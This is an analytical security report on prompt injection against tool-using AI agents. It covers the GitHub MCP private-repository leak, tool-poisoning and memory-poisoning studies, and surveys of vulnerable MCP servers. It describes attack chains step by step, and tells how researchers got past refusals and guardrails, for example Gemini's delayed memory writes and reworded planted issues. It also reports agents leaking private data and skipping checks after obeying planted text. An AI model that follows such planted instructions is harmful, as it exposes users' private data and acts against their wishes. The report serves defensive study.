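Each route has three edges, so PED is 3. The broker here is Claude Desktop and the GitHub server together.

To leak private code, the agent must both read the private repository and open a public pull request. If it only reads the repository, the information stays in the owner's own conversation. If it only opens the pull request, it publishes text that the attacker already had. Publishing that text is still a privileged action, because the attacker had no right to publish from the owner's account, but it does little harm. The shortest complete leak takes six moves, three for the private read and three for the pull request. It also took six moves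 for the supplier's email to extract a contract, but that information left in a reply rather than on a public web page.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison recalled an earlier worry that users would combine several MCP servers, one with access to private data, another that brought in an attacker's text and perhaps a third that could send data out. GitHub's server did all three by itself, so the data never had to cross from one server to another and the protocol's separation between servers could not protect the owner.

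### What the broker could have refused

The most direct remedy is a narrower token. GitHub already offered fine-grained personal access tokens, which users can limit to chosen repositories. flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* argues that this made the supposed vulnerability just a configuration mistake, and that limiting the token to the repositories the agent needs eliminates the attack surface. If the token had covered only the Pacman repository, GitHub would have blocked the agent from reading private repositories, and the demonstration would have failed.

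But "eliminates" is too strong, because if that token allowed writing, a planted issue could still lead the agent to change the game's files or publish something under the owner's name. The owner also has to know in advance which repositories a task needs. Someone with thirty projects must either manage thirty tokens or issue a broader one, and fixing a bug that a private library causes in a public program requires access to both. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting access, but says token permissions are often too rigid for agents.

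Separate tokens also don't stop the attack if the broker picks whichever one fits the model's request. Such a broker would attach the private repository's token when the model requests a private file. Before the agent reads the issue, the owner or a rule outside the model's control has to fix which token the broker will use.

A second remedy is to let the session's history limit what the agent may do next. Under one such rule, a session that has read public text may not read private code. This would have stopped the demonstration at the private read, but it fails if the private read comes first. If the owner asks the agent to explain some private code and then, in the same session, to look at the public issues, the code is already in the context when the agent reads a planted issue. The issue then only has to get the agent to write the code somewhere public.

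Invariant Labs proposed a stricter rule that covers both orders. Its example policy compares the repository named in each call with those named earlier in the session, and raises a violation if they differ. The rule is simple to enforce because it requires checking only the calls' arguments, without judging the text. But it also blocks harmless work, such as comparing two private repositories or two public ones. The owner would have to start a new session for each repository and carry over any findings by hand. Enforcement systems that track where each piece of text came from are designed to block less.

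The third remedy is to require approval for writes. This interrupts the user less often than approving every call, and it gives them a last chance to withhold the private text. The owner would have seen a proposed pull request about their salary and their move abroad, which is hard to miss, but they could much more easily overlook a few lines of private code in a long and otherwise sensible change. Approval also takes the user's time even when nothing is wrong, which is presumably why people choose "Always Allow".

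The counts for these options, under the convention that an approval adds one edge, are:

| Control | Private read | Public write | Complete leak | PED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always Allow" | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Token for the public repository only | no route | 3 | no route | 3 |
| One repository per session | no route | 3 | no route | 3 |
| Approval of writes | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Approval of every call | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

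PED is a poor way to rank these controls. The narrow token and the session rule make this leak impossible but don't change the count. Only approval of every call raises the count, and that control works only as long as the user reads the requests.

### What the protocol's rules would have stopped

Most of the MCP specification's detailed rules on tokens deal with a token reaching the wrong party, which did not happen in the GitHub case.

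A server must reject tokens issued for a different service, and a client must name the server it intends to use when it requests a token. Together these rules prevent a dishonest or compromised service from using a token it has received to access another service. According to WorkOS (2026), the requirement for clients was introduced in the protocol's revision of 18 June 2025, about three weeks after the disclosure, and implementers still often omit it. The attack would have worked even if Claude Desktop and the GitHub server had followed both rules, because the owner had authorised that server.

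Another rule forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to a downstream service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to use a separate token, issued by the downstream service's own authorisation server. *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons, including that passthrough may let clients bypass limits the MCP server is supposed to enforce and may cause the downstream service's logs to attribute requests to the wrong party. A separate token fixes both problems, but if it covers all the owner's repositories, an attacker can exploit it just as easily through a planted issue.

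The rules on confused deputies concern proxy servers, which connect many clients to another company's service. Suppose a proxy gives agents access to a calendar service, and the calendar company identifies the proxy by one fixed ID. Once a user has approved that ID, the company's login page may set a cookie in the user's browser and skip the approval prompt next time. If an attacker registers their own client with the proxy and gets the user to follow a link, the cookie makes the login page treat the request as already approved. The proxy then sends the attacker's client a code that the attacker can exchange for access to the user's calendar.

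The proxy is a deputy in Hardy's sense because it applies an approval given for one client to a different client. The proxy can prevent this by getting the user's consent for each client separately before it contacts the calendar company. In the GitHub attack, the only client was Claude Desktop, which the owner had connected deliberately, so the owner would have learned nothing new from another consent request.

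The advice to request few scopes at first, and more as needed, comes closest to addressing the fault. If the server had separate scopes for public and private repositories, the attempt to read private files could have brought up a consent screen. The owner, who was waiting for a summary of Pacman issues, might well have refused.

That protection would not last long, because a client that asks for additional scopes should also include those it requested before, so that earlier work doesn't stop. An owner who had used the agent on private code the previous week could therefore have a token that already covered private repositories, and no consent screen would appear. The protection also requires the server to distinguish public from private repositories. The example scopes in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) permit reading or writing files without distinguishing whose files they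 are. If the server ran on the owner's machine and took its token from the environment, the authorisation rules would not apply to it.

### What changed by late 2026

GitHub's first relevant change came in August 2025, when it announced that its remote MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys, and would block any call containing one unless the user chose to go ahead (GitHub, 2025). It presented this as a defence against prompt injection, and noted that it would not stop leaks of other data. Salary details and travel plans are not credentials, so the scanner would probably have let the pull request through.

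In December, GitHub (2025) began stripping hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests before passing them to the model. This is on by default, but it doesn't remove visible instructions. The same release added lockdown mode, an optional setting for public repositories that withholds from the model any content written by people without push access (permission to change the repository's files directly). If the attacker's issue never enters the context, neither of the two routes exists, and that attacker's distance becomes infinite.

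Lockdown mode is the only one of these changes that addresses where the text came from, but it has a serious drawback for a public project. Projects have public issues largely so that strangers can report bugs, and an agent in lockdown mode cannot help with those reports. The mode's coverage in December is also uncertain. In its announcement, GitHub named the tools that fetch a single issue or its comments, but not the tool that lists issues, and the demonstration began by listing issues. Elsewhere, GitHub describes the mode more broadly as covering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

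The filter, which was meant to protect against misuse of a user's authority, had faults. In versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1, when several people shared a server over the web, it checked everyone's requests with the credentials of the first person to log in, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026). The resulting wrong answers could let an outsider's text reach the model, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*. Aikido lists a separate fault in the mode's authorisation checks, which GitHub fixed in version 1.0.3.

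GitHub (2026) still described version 1.4.0 of the server, released on 17 June, as a way to browse code across any repository the user can access. Users can now load individual tools, or choose a read-only mode that removes the pull request from the graph. Both are optional, and an agent in read-only mode can't make the changes needed to fix bugs.

The protocol changed more than the server did, but most of the changes addressed other problems. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the revisions of 28 July 2026, including new checks that a login response comes from the expected authorisation server. None of the revisions adds a record of who wrote the text in a tool's result. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* similarly concludes that the new rules improve how a client logs in to a server but leave authorisation of individual requests outside the specification.

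One revision of the protocol removed sessions, so each request stands alone and a session rule is harder to enforce at the server. A server that needs to remember earlier calls can issue an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. The identifier is a poor basis for a security rule, because a model following an attacker's text could omit it or request a new one. The host still has the whole conversation, so it is the better place to enforce the rule.

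Another revision lets a server answer a call by asking for the user's confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the head of product at the database company Supabase describes plans to use this before the server runs a query that would delete data. GitHub's server could do the same before it publishes anything in a public repository.

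In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described the same kind of attack on another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for agents. The tested workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It could read the organisation's other repositories and post comments. A planted issue led the agent to fetch a file from a private repository and post its contents as a public comment.

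The graph again has three edges to the private read and three to the public write. This time the authority came from the workflow's own permissions, and no user had to ask the agent to look at the issue. GitHub had guardrails to prevent such leaks, but Levi got past them by trying variations of the text.

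## How often a set of tools contains a complete path

In the GitHub attack of 2025, one tool server brought in a stranger's text, opened private files and published their contents. Few servers can do all of this, so whether an agent can leak data usually depends on which servers its user has combined. A survey of individually dangerous servers can therefore miss most of the danger. Three surveys of public MCP servers, published between September 2025 and September 2026, each measured a different part of the path.

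### Sources, private reads and outlets

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, sort tools by what they could contribute to a leak. A source (which the paper calls an external ingestion tool) brings in text that an outsider may have written, such as a web page. A private read (a privacy access tool) opens the user's files, messages or other sensitive data. An outlet (a network access tool) sends or publishes text. A complete path needs one of each.

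Suppose an agent has these five tools:

| Tool | Label |
|---|---|
| Web page reader | Source |
| Public issue reader | Source |
| File reader | Private read |
| Customer database query | Private read |
| Email sender | Outlet |

There are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 complete paths. Removing one tool has these effects:

| Tool removed | Complete paths left | PED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| Web page reader | 2 | 3 |
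| File reader | 2 | 3 |
| Email sender | 0 | 3 |

Removing the email sender stops the leak but leaves PED at 3, as blocking outgoing messages did with the supplier's email. PED would become infinite only if the user removed both sources, or every tool that can do something the outsider has no right to do.

This result depends on correct labels. The web page reader may also be an outlet, since the address it requests can carry text out. If so, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete paths, and removing the email sender still leaves 4. Zhao and colleagues labelled only six of the 487 sources as outlets too, so they may have missed some.

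### Few servers complete a path alone

Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two hosting platforms and a public list, taking only servers they could run directly from a package. A language model read each tool's description and proposed labels, and three reviewers checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. At this stage, 5,666 tools looked risky. The researchers then ran those tools through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using planted test data where they could. The reviewers checked the logs to see whether each tool could do what its description suggested.

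| Confirmed label | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 487 | 128 |
| Private read | 406 | 155 |
| Outlet | 190 | 96 |
| At least one label | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| All three labels | 2 | 2 (0.15%) |

Some of the tools excluded when the count fell from 5,666 to 1,062 may still be harmful. About 30 per cent of the servers needed accounts or keys that the researchers found hard to get, and others needed complicated setups or did not run reliably. The confirmed figures are therefore probably too low.

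Only 2 servers in 1,360 have all three labels, which sounds reassuring until a user connects several servers. The paper does not estimate how often a collection of servers contains a complete path, but its counts allow a rough calculation. If a user picked servers at random from this sample, the chance of having all three labels would be:

| Servers connected | Chance of a complete path |
|---|---|
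| 1 | 0.15% |
| 5 | about 4% |
| 10 | about 21% |
| 20 | about 60% |

(The published breakdown of servers by label adds up to 368 instead of 370, which is too small a gap to affect these figures much.)

The random draw probably understates the risk for a general-purpose assistant, because users don't pick servers at random. Someone who wants help with office work is likely to connect a web reader, a file reader and an email account, which together complete a path. Some host applications also have built-in tools for handling files or running commands, which a count of servers leaves out. Of the 1,360 servers, 1,358 lack a complete path on their own, so inspecting each server separately would reveal little about the combinations users build.

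### A path is not yet an attack

Zhao and colleagues also built and tested ten chains of popular tools, nine across different servers and one within a single Microsoft 365 server. For each chain, they planted instructions in content that the source would fetch, then made a routine request in Cursor with automatic approval on. They repeated each test ten times.

Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The planted text reached the model's context every time, so the outcome depended on whether the model went on to make the calls. The chain of a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail leaked in eight attempts out of ten. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had no natural reason to use these together, but a more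 inventive attacker might have found one.

They then ran the Gmail chain on several models and in five client programs, with three versions of the planted text and five attempts at each combination. Adding up their results gives:

| Model | Leaks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
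| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 75 |

The tools, the number of paths and PED were the same throughout. The harness also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1, which leaked in 9 of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex and in 3 of 60 in the other four harnesses.

Finding 0 leaks in 75 attempts is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 4 per cent. The attempts also used only three fixed texts, while an attacker can keep rewriting the text.

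In real use, the user also has to request something that brings in the planted text and allow the tool calls. Approval prompts will stop some attacks, but Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20 per cent of new users and over 40 per cent of experienced ones let the agent run with full automatic approval.

### What the code adds to the labels

A tool may be able to do more than its description suggests. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for such cases with MCP-BiFlow, a program that traces data through a server's source code without running it.

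MCP-BiFlow first finds the function that handles each tool, which is difficult because developers register tools in many ways. It then checks whether the tool's arguments can reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It also traces the tool's result backwards to see whether the content came from outside. It discards a path if a check in the code blocks it, and uses a language model only for ambiguous cases.

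MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four existing analysers found 11. This test contained no safe code, so it couldn't measure false alarms. The survey of 15,452 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories gives a better idea of them. MCP-BiFlow reported 549 groups of suspicious paths in 424 servers. Hou and colleagues rejected 216 groups in a first manual review, most often because the input did not control the target of the request. In a final review, they applied the stricter standard they used for reporting flaws to developers and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

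That is about 0.6 per cent of the repositories, but 111 of the 118 paths allowed code execution, which can make a tool's label badly wrong. One confirmed case was a text editor that passed a folder name into a system command without proper checks. A user would label it from its description as a tool for reading and writing files, but an outsider whose text reached the model could use it to run commands, which can fetch a page, read a private file or send data out. In the five-tool example, a file reader with this fault would still allow the leak after the user removed the email sender.

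Another server searched a website's public security reports and ran part of the site's response as code. Anyone who controlled that response could run code on the server's machine without influencing the model. Like the route through the coding assistant's setup program, this route has a single edge.

All 118 confirmed paths ended in a sensitive operation: 111 in code execution, 5 in database queries and 2 in web requests. The count therefore gives almost no information about how often tools just pass text from outsiders to the model, the first step in an indirect prompt injection.

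### How often outside text gets through

In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured that first step. They drew 20 servers at random from 86 popular ones and sampled up to ten tools from each, 177 in all. Their program, MCPSec, gave the language model GPT-5.4 only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, without examining the code or running the tools. The model inferred where each tool's data probably came from, then judged whether an outsider could write that data, whether the wording would stay intact, whether the output could express an instruction and whether the server would filter it.

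MCPSec flagged 143 tools. To check them, the researchers ran the tools on harmless inputs and recorded the data twice, once when it arrived from outside and once when the tool returned its result:

| What reached the model's context | Flagged tools |
|---|---|
| Outside text, word for word | 16 (11.2%) |
| Outside text, altered but still able to carry instructions | 88 (61.5%) |
| Metadata only | 20 (14.0%) |
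| No outside data | 19 (13.3%) |

Of the flagged tools, 104 (72.7 per cent) could carry data that an attacker controls into the context. That is at least 59 per cent of the full sample of 177, compared with the 4 per cent of tools that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as sources. Much of the gap comes from the samples, since Zhang and colleagues chose only servers that use outside data. They also looked at individual fields in a tool's result, which someone labelling tools by their main purpose could easily miss. For example, a tool for looking up user profiles counts if strangers can write their own biographies.

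Code inspection showed that 132 of the 143 flagged tools did not filter outside text at all, and only 6 filtered it effectively. In most cases where an attack looked implausible, the tool happened to return only a number, an identifier or a status. A developer who later adds a comment field to that result could open the path without noticing.

In controlled tests, the researchers confirmed that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable, and MCPSec had flagged 94 of them. The other 82 tools are not known to be safe, because the researchers could not test some of them ethically or without paid access. A tool counts as vulnerable if an outsider's text can reach the context in a form that could work as an instruction, whether or not a model follows it. This is a sensible way to judge a server, because its developer doesn't choose the model, but it doesn't show that an attack would succeed. On the graph,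 the tests confirmed the edge from the source to the context, but not the two edges that lead to a privileged action.

The researchers did complete one attack. They asked an agent to summarise a web page, and text on the page led it to use a browser tool that runs scripts. The script read test login data stored in the browser and sent it to an outside server, so this one tool could both read private data and send it out.

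### Two harmless calls

MCPSec judges each tool in isolation, so it misses risks that come from combining tools. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) give a simple example, which they observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the whole new project on GitHub. The configuration file contains an API key, a secret code that gives access to a paid or protected service. The agent copies the file with a file-editing tool, then makes the key public by publishing the project with Git, the standard program for managing versions of code.

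Both tools worked correctly, and the user had asked for both actions. No outsider wrote any of the instructions, so this was not privilege escalation, and PED can't be measured without an untrusted input to count from. But the agent connected a private read to an outlet without being prompted to, and an attacker needs the same kind of pair.

A fixed rule for each tool doesn't help much here. Banning file copies or Git would make a coding agent useless, and Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly switch off a blanket restriction such as blocking all network access. Whether the agent should publish a file depends on what is in it and where it came from. Adam and colleagues also warn that a tool's description can omit an effect. For example, a file-writing tool might also report usage statistics to its developer. They propose working out a tool's effects from its code and enforcing a policy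 for each call, though they have only preliminary results from one real server.

*MCPHunt* (2026) measured how often agents connected to several servers move data where a policy forbids it. The rate ranged from 11.5 to 41.3 per cent across five models. How the data moved predicted violations better than which model was used. Adding warnings to the prompt reduced the rate to as little as 0.3 per cent, but the benefit varied between models. Even if warnings work well against an agent's carelessness, they may not work as well against text written to overcome them.

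### Tool descriptions as a second way in

Outside text can enter through a tool's description as well as its results. The harness adds the description, which explains what the tool is for, to the model's context when a server connects. In tool poisoning, the server's developer hides instructions in that description. The model may follow them while using a different, genuine tool, even if the user never calls the poisoned one.

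The route is again three edges long:

tool description → context → broker → privileged action

But the untrusted input is now present from the first turn, even if the agent never opens a web page or an email. Any tool, even a clock, can be a source if an untrusted developer wrote its description, so removing both original sources in the five-tool example would make PED infinite only if the developers of the remaining tools were trustworthy.

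*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of this attack. The researchers took 353 genuine tools from 45 real servers and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. They checked the cases by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed using a genuine tool for the harmful action, so the figures don't show whether a broker would have refused the call.

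The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5 per cent, and the highest was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one detail of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, 46.7 per cent of the time. They are also the hardest for a user to spot, because the expected tool runs at the expected time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3 per cent. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned description.

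Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. One result that supports this is that turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate against the small model Qwen3-8b from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent. Model size had a less consistent effect. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date.

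The closest results for newer models come from *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested a related system in which web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. It counted how often the model called a malicious tool, whereas in MCPTox the harm came through genuine ones, so the percentages are not comparable between the two. Within the newer test, five conditions relied mainly on the wording of the tool's description. Their average success rates were:

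| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% |

On average, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted the attacks better than their predecessors, so greater capability did not bring greater vulnerability in these tests. Results varied widely by condition, however. Claude Opus 4.6 never called the malicious tool in three of the five conditions, but did so 38 and 50 per cent of the time in the other two. Two further conditions exploited the protocol instead of the wording, and succeeded in 94 and 100 per cent of attempts on average against the three newest models tested. Greater scepticism towards tool descriptions gives little protection against such attacks.

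Poisoned descriptions may not be rare. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 640 publicly reachable MCP servers and audited 414 of them with an automated program, which reported tool poisoning on 47, or about 11 per cent. The program's findings do not show that anyone had used the descriptions in an attack.

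## Instructions that stay in an agent's memory

If an agent has no persistent memory, an attacker's text is gone when the user starts a new session, because the harness builds a new context. Persistent memory can carry that text from one session into the next. In memory poisoning, the attacker's text leads the agent to store an entry in memory. Days or weeks later, the harness retrieves the entry for a different task, and the model receives it as established information.

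### How an entry gets in and comes back

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, describe an agent with memory as having five parts:

A = ⟨F, T, M, Φ_ret, Φ_upd⟩

F generates the agent's actions, T is its set of tools and M is its stored memory. Φ_ret(M, x) retrieves the entries relevant to a task x, and Φ_upd(M, δ) adds new information δ to the memory. An attacker needs to influence Φ_upd only once, because Φ_ret can return the same entry for many later tasks.

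Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent retrieves the stored entry during a harmless task and the entry changes which tools the agent calls, or in what order. So there are two success rates to measure, one for storing the entry and one for its later effect, and a defence may lower one without affecting the other.

Text can enter an agent's memory in three common ways. The agent may have a tool for saving preferences, which the model calls like any other tool. The harness may summarise a conversation and keep the summary. Or the system may store search results and recent patterns of use. The broker can refuse a call to a memory tool or show it to the user, but an automatic summary may involve no call to refuse, and the conversation being summarised includes any web page the agent read during it.

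What an entry can do later depends on its content:

| Kind of entry | Example | Effect on later tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A supplier's new bank account number | Changes an argument, such as the payee |
| Preference | A favourite tool or provider | Changes which tool the agent chooses |
| Goal | Keeping an outsider informed of the user's work | Adds calls that nobody requested |
| Procedure | A quick way of making payments | Removes or reorders checks |

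Preferences, goals and procedures can all work as instructions. A false fact contains no instruction, so it works by data injection, like the attacker's installation guide. A filter that looks for commands might catch the planted goal but is unlikely to stop a false bank account number. But a false fact matters only when a task needs it, while a preference for one tool can affect every task that tool could do.

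### ChatGPT in 2024 and Gemini in 2025

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it in 2024 and published the results in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The post covers three sources of untrusted text: a Google document that the user refers to in a chat, an uploaded image and a web page. The document worked well, and ChatGPT stored each of its bullet points as a separate memory and used them in later conversations. Rehberger could plant dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones.

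Planting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT read the injected text but at first refused to call its memory tool, and Rehberger got past the refusal only some of the time. He inferred that the protection depended on a model's judgement, since a fixed rule against saving memories after browsing would have stopped every attempt. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

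Stored instructions could do more damage than false facts. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes one that made ChatGPT stop working in every new chat until the user deleted the instruction. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a web page planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server. The app sent this data in its requests for an invisible image on that server. One visit to the page was enough to leak all later chats.

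OpenAI already had a check on image addresses but relied on each app to run it, and the Mac app, like the iPhone app before it, did not. Rehberger reported the complete attack in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the app in September. The fix blocked the images, but Embrace The Red pointed out that a web page could still write to the user's memory.

Google gave Gemini a stronger protection, which generally stopped it from calling sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted data. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how Rehberger got around this by delaying the write to memory. A document contained instructions to save the memory when the user next replied. When the user answered an innocent question, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request and stored a false nickname, age and set of beliefs.

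Google rated the likelihood and the impact as low. This was defensible for a chatbot that showed a notice whenever it saved something, but the same weakness would matter more in an agent that takes payment details from its memory. Techzine reports that Google had earlier restricted the links Gemini could display, which removed the known way to send data out, but had not addressed the delayed calls. Both companies had blocked a way to send data out without fixing the underlying weakness.

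Blocking outlets one at a time is unreliable because each new tool may add another. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how Gemini's browser could send the user's saved information and location to an outsider even after Google had restricted images and links. This leak takes only three moves if the saved information is already in the context, because the agent doesn't have to fetch anything private first.

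*Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier, 2025) presents a broader study of Gemini, in which researchers demonstrated 14 attacks through ordinary channels such as emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Permanent memory poisoning was one of the study's five classes of threat.

### Planted preferences in 2026

By early 2026, businesses were using memory poisoning to advertise. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes links that opened an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing an instruction to remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. Some of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. According to Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned*, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days.

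This count of attempts does not show how many worked. The Decoder's *Some summarize with AI buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a successful demonstration in which an assistant stored a fictitious website as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. It also reports that success varied between assistants and changed as developers improved the defences.

The attack is hard to defend against because the outsider's text arrives as the user's own message. Even a harness that labels web pages and emails as untrusted would label this text as coming from the user. The obvious protection is to let a link fill in a prompt but not send it. In an undated test, one developer, giriaryan694-a11y, found that Claude worked this way and also displayed a warning. Google and Microsoft had removed or restricted automatic sending, while ChatGPT still sent the prompt without a warning. The products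 may have changed since.

Such protections stop the link but not a poisoned page that the agent reads while working. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a threat model by the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page about travel disruption as a fact, then relies on it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

When several people share an agent's memory, the attacker may be another user. Red Sky Alliance's *MINJA* describes an attack that plants entries through ordinary queries, without access to the stored memory. The attack stored its entries in more than 95 per cent of attempts and achieved its goal in more than 70 per cent, using the older models GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. A later paper on agents for health records cautioned that these figures came from idealised conditions.

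### When a stored preference chooses the tool

Xu and colleagues tested how strongly a planted entry could influence an agent's tool calls. They used GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex. For each framework, they selected 36 tools, including web search, email, databases and code execution, and had a language model write ordinary tasks for those tools.

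In the basic test, each tool had two versions that did the same thing, one labelled safe and the other risky. The agent's instructions were to prefer the safe one. The researchers stored a preference for the risky version in the agent's memory, cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task. The attack succeeded if the agent used the risky version. Another test required a fixed sequence of calls, such as checking a payment's risk and verifying the user before paying, and any missing or misplaced step counted as a successful attack.

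| Effect of the planted entry | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent chose the risky tool | 97.2–100% |
| Agent skipped or reordered steps | 52.8–69.4% |
| Effect spread to other kinds of task | 97.2–100% |
| Effect persisted over a long series of tasks | 100% |
| Effect returned after the user asked for safe tools | 100% |

The ranges cover all three models and both frameworks. Without the planted entry, the success rate was 0 per cent throughout. The persistence test ran for more than 30 rounds with no further action by the attacker. In the last test, the user's correction changed the conversation but left the stored preference in place, so the agent returned to the risky tools in later tasks.

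These rates are less alarming than they look. In the examples that the paper prints, the planted preference came in the user's turn with a direct request to store it permanently, and the agent's standing instructions were to follow the user's stored preferences. A helpful agent should usually comply. The "risky" tools were also only labelled copies, so choosing one caused no real harm. The experiment does establish that the agent cannot tell a planted preference from a genuine one once it is in memory, but it gives little evidence of how often a web page could plant one.

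Some variations were closer to ordinary use. When a summariser condensed the conversation before storing it, the planted preference remained in only 61 to 64 per cent of cases, but whenever it remained, it determined which tool the agent chose. Adding 100 harmless entries to the memory made little difference, and the attack's success rates were still between 91.7 and 100 per cent.

Xu and colleagues then tried a defence that kept the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate stores. In its full form, the system prompt also instructed the model to ignore any preference that conflicted with a rule. The risky tool was chosen at these rates:

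| Framework and model | One store | Two stores | Two stores and priority for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

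Separate stores did little without the priority instruction. Even with both, the same Claude model chose the risky tool in 2.8 per cent of cases in one framework and 58.3 per cent in the other. The priority order was only text in the context, so the model could fail to follow it. A broker that always refused the risky tool would have worked in every test condition, but it would also have prevented the user from ever choosing that tool.

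### Why five moves can be easier than three

The route through memory has five edges:

page → context → memory → later context → broker → executed action

A write to memory counts as one move here, whether a tool or a summariser does it. Putting the broker between the first context and the memory would make the total six moves.

These five edges determine PED only if the agent has no shorter route to a privileged action. If it can take the same action in the session in which it reads the page, that route has three edges and PED is 3. A write through a memory tool can also be a privileged action, since the page's author has no right to change the user's stored information. That write is also three edges from the page.

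Suppose a developer closes both short routes by giving sessions that read the web no payment tool and having the harness write the memory by summarising each session. If the payment sessions recall those summaries, PED rises from 3 to 5. The longer route can be easier to attack than the short ones, although the developer might take the higher PED as a clear improvement.

One reason is that the text may lose the label showing its source before it is recalled. During the first session, the harness can mark a web page as a tool result, and the model may have learned to distrust instructions in tool results. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the harness introduced the recalled entry as the user's long-term preference. Text can lose its source in a similar way when one agent passes a message to another.

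If recalled text has lost the label identifying its source, the model can't recover that label by reading more carefully, because a sentence looks the same whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that an attacker can imitate any sign of trustworthiness in the text itself. They want software outside the model to attach and check the label, including when text enters memory. Their proof is only a sketch and doesn't establish how often imitation succeeds, but the basic point is sound.

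Human approval is also weaker after a delay. A user who has just asked for a summary of a web page may be suspicious if the agent proposes a payment. But if the page puts a wrong account number in the agent's memory and the user asks for a payment weeks later, the request for approval looks normal. The person approving it may have forgotten the page or, in a shared system, may never have seen it.

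Recall also gives the attacker repeated chances, as sending many emails does, but from a single planted entry. If a stored entry has a probability p of causing the action in each session, and the sessions are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, this is 5 per cent for one session, about 40 per cent for ten and about 92 per cent for fifty. These numbers are only illustrative. Real sessions are even less independent than repeated emails, because the entry's text never varies. The agent also won't retrieve the entry in many sessions.

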